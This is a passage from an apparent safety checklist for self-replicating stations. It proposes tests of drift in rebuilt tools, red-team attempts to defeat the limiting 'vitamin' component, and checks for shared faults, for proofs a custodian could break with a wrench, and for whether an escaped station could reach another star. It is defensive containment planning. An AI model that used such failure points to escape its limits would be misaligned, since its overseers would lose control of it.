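5. Make the workshop rebuild its own tools at least 20 times, and measure each set against a standard that came from somewhere else. Refuse the launch if the errors keep growing.
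6. Give a skilled team, with AI help, several years to make the vitamin part, salvage it, or build copies with less of it.
7. Look for any single fault that would disable two safeguards. Treat those two as one when calculating the failure chance.
8. List the assumptions behind every proof, and mark each one that the custodian could break with a wrench.
9. Work out whether a station that escaped all its limits could reach another star. If it could, don't count on having several designs to contain the damage.
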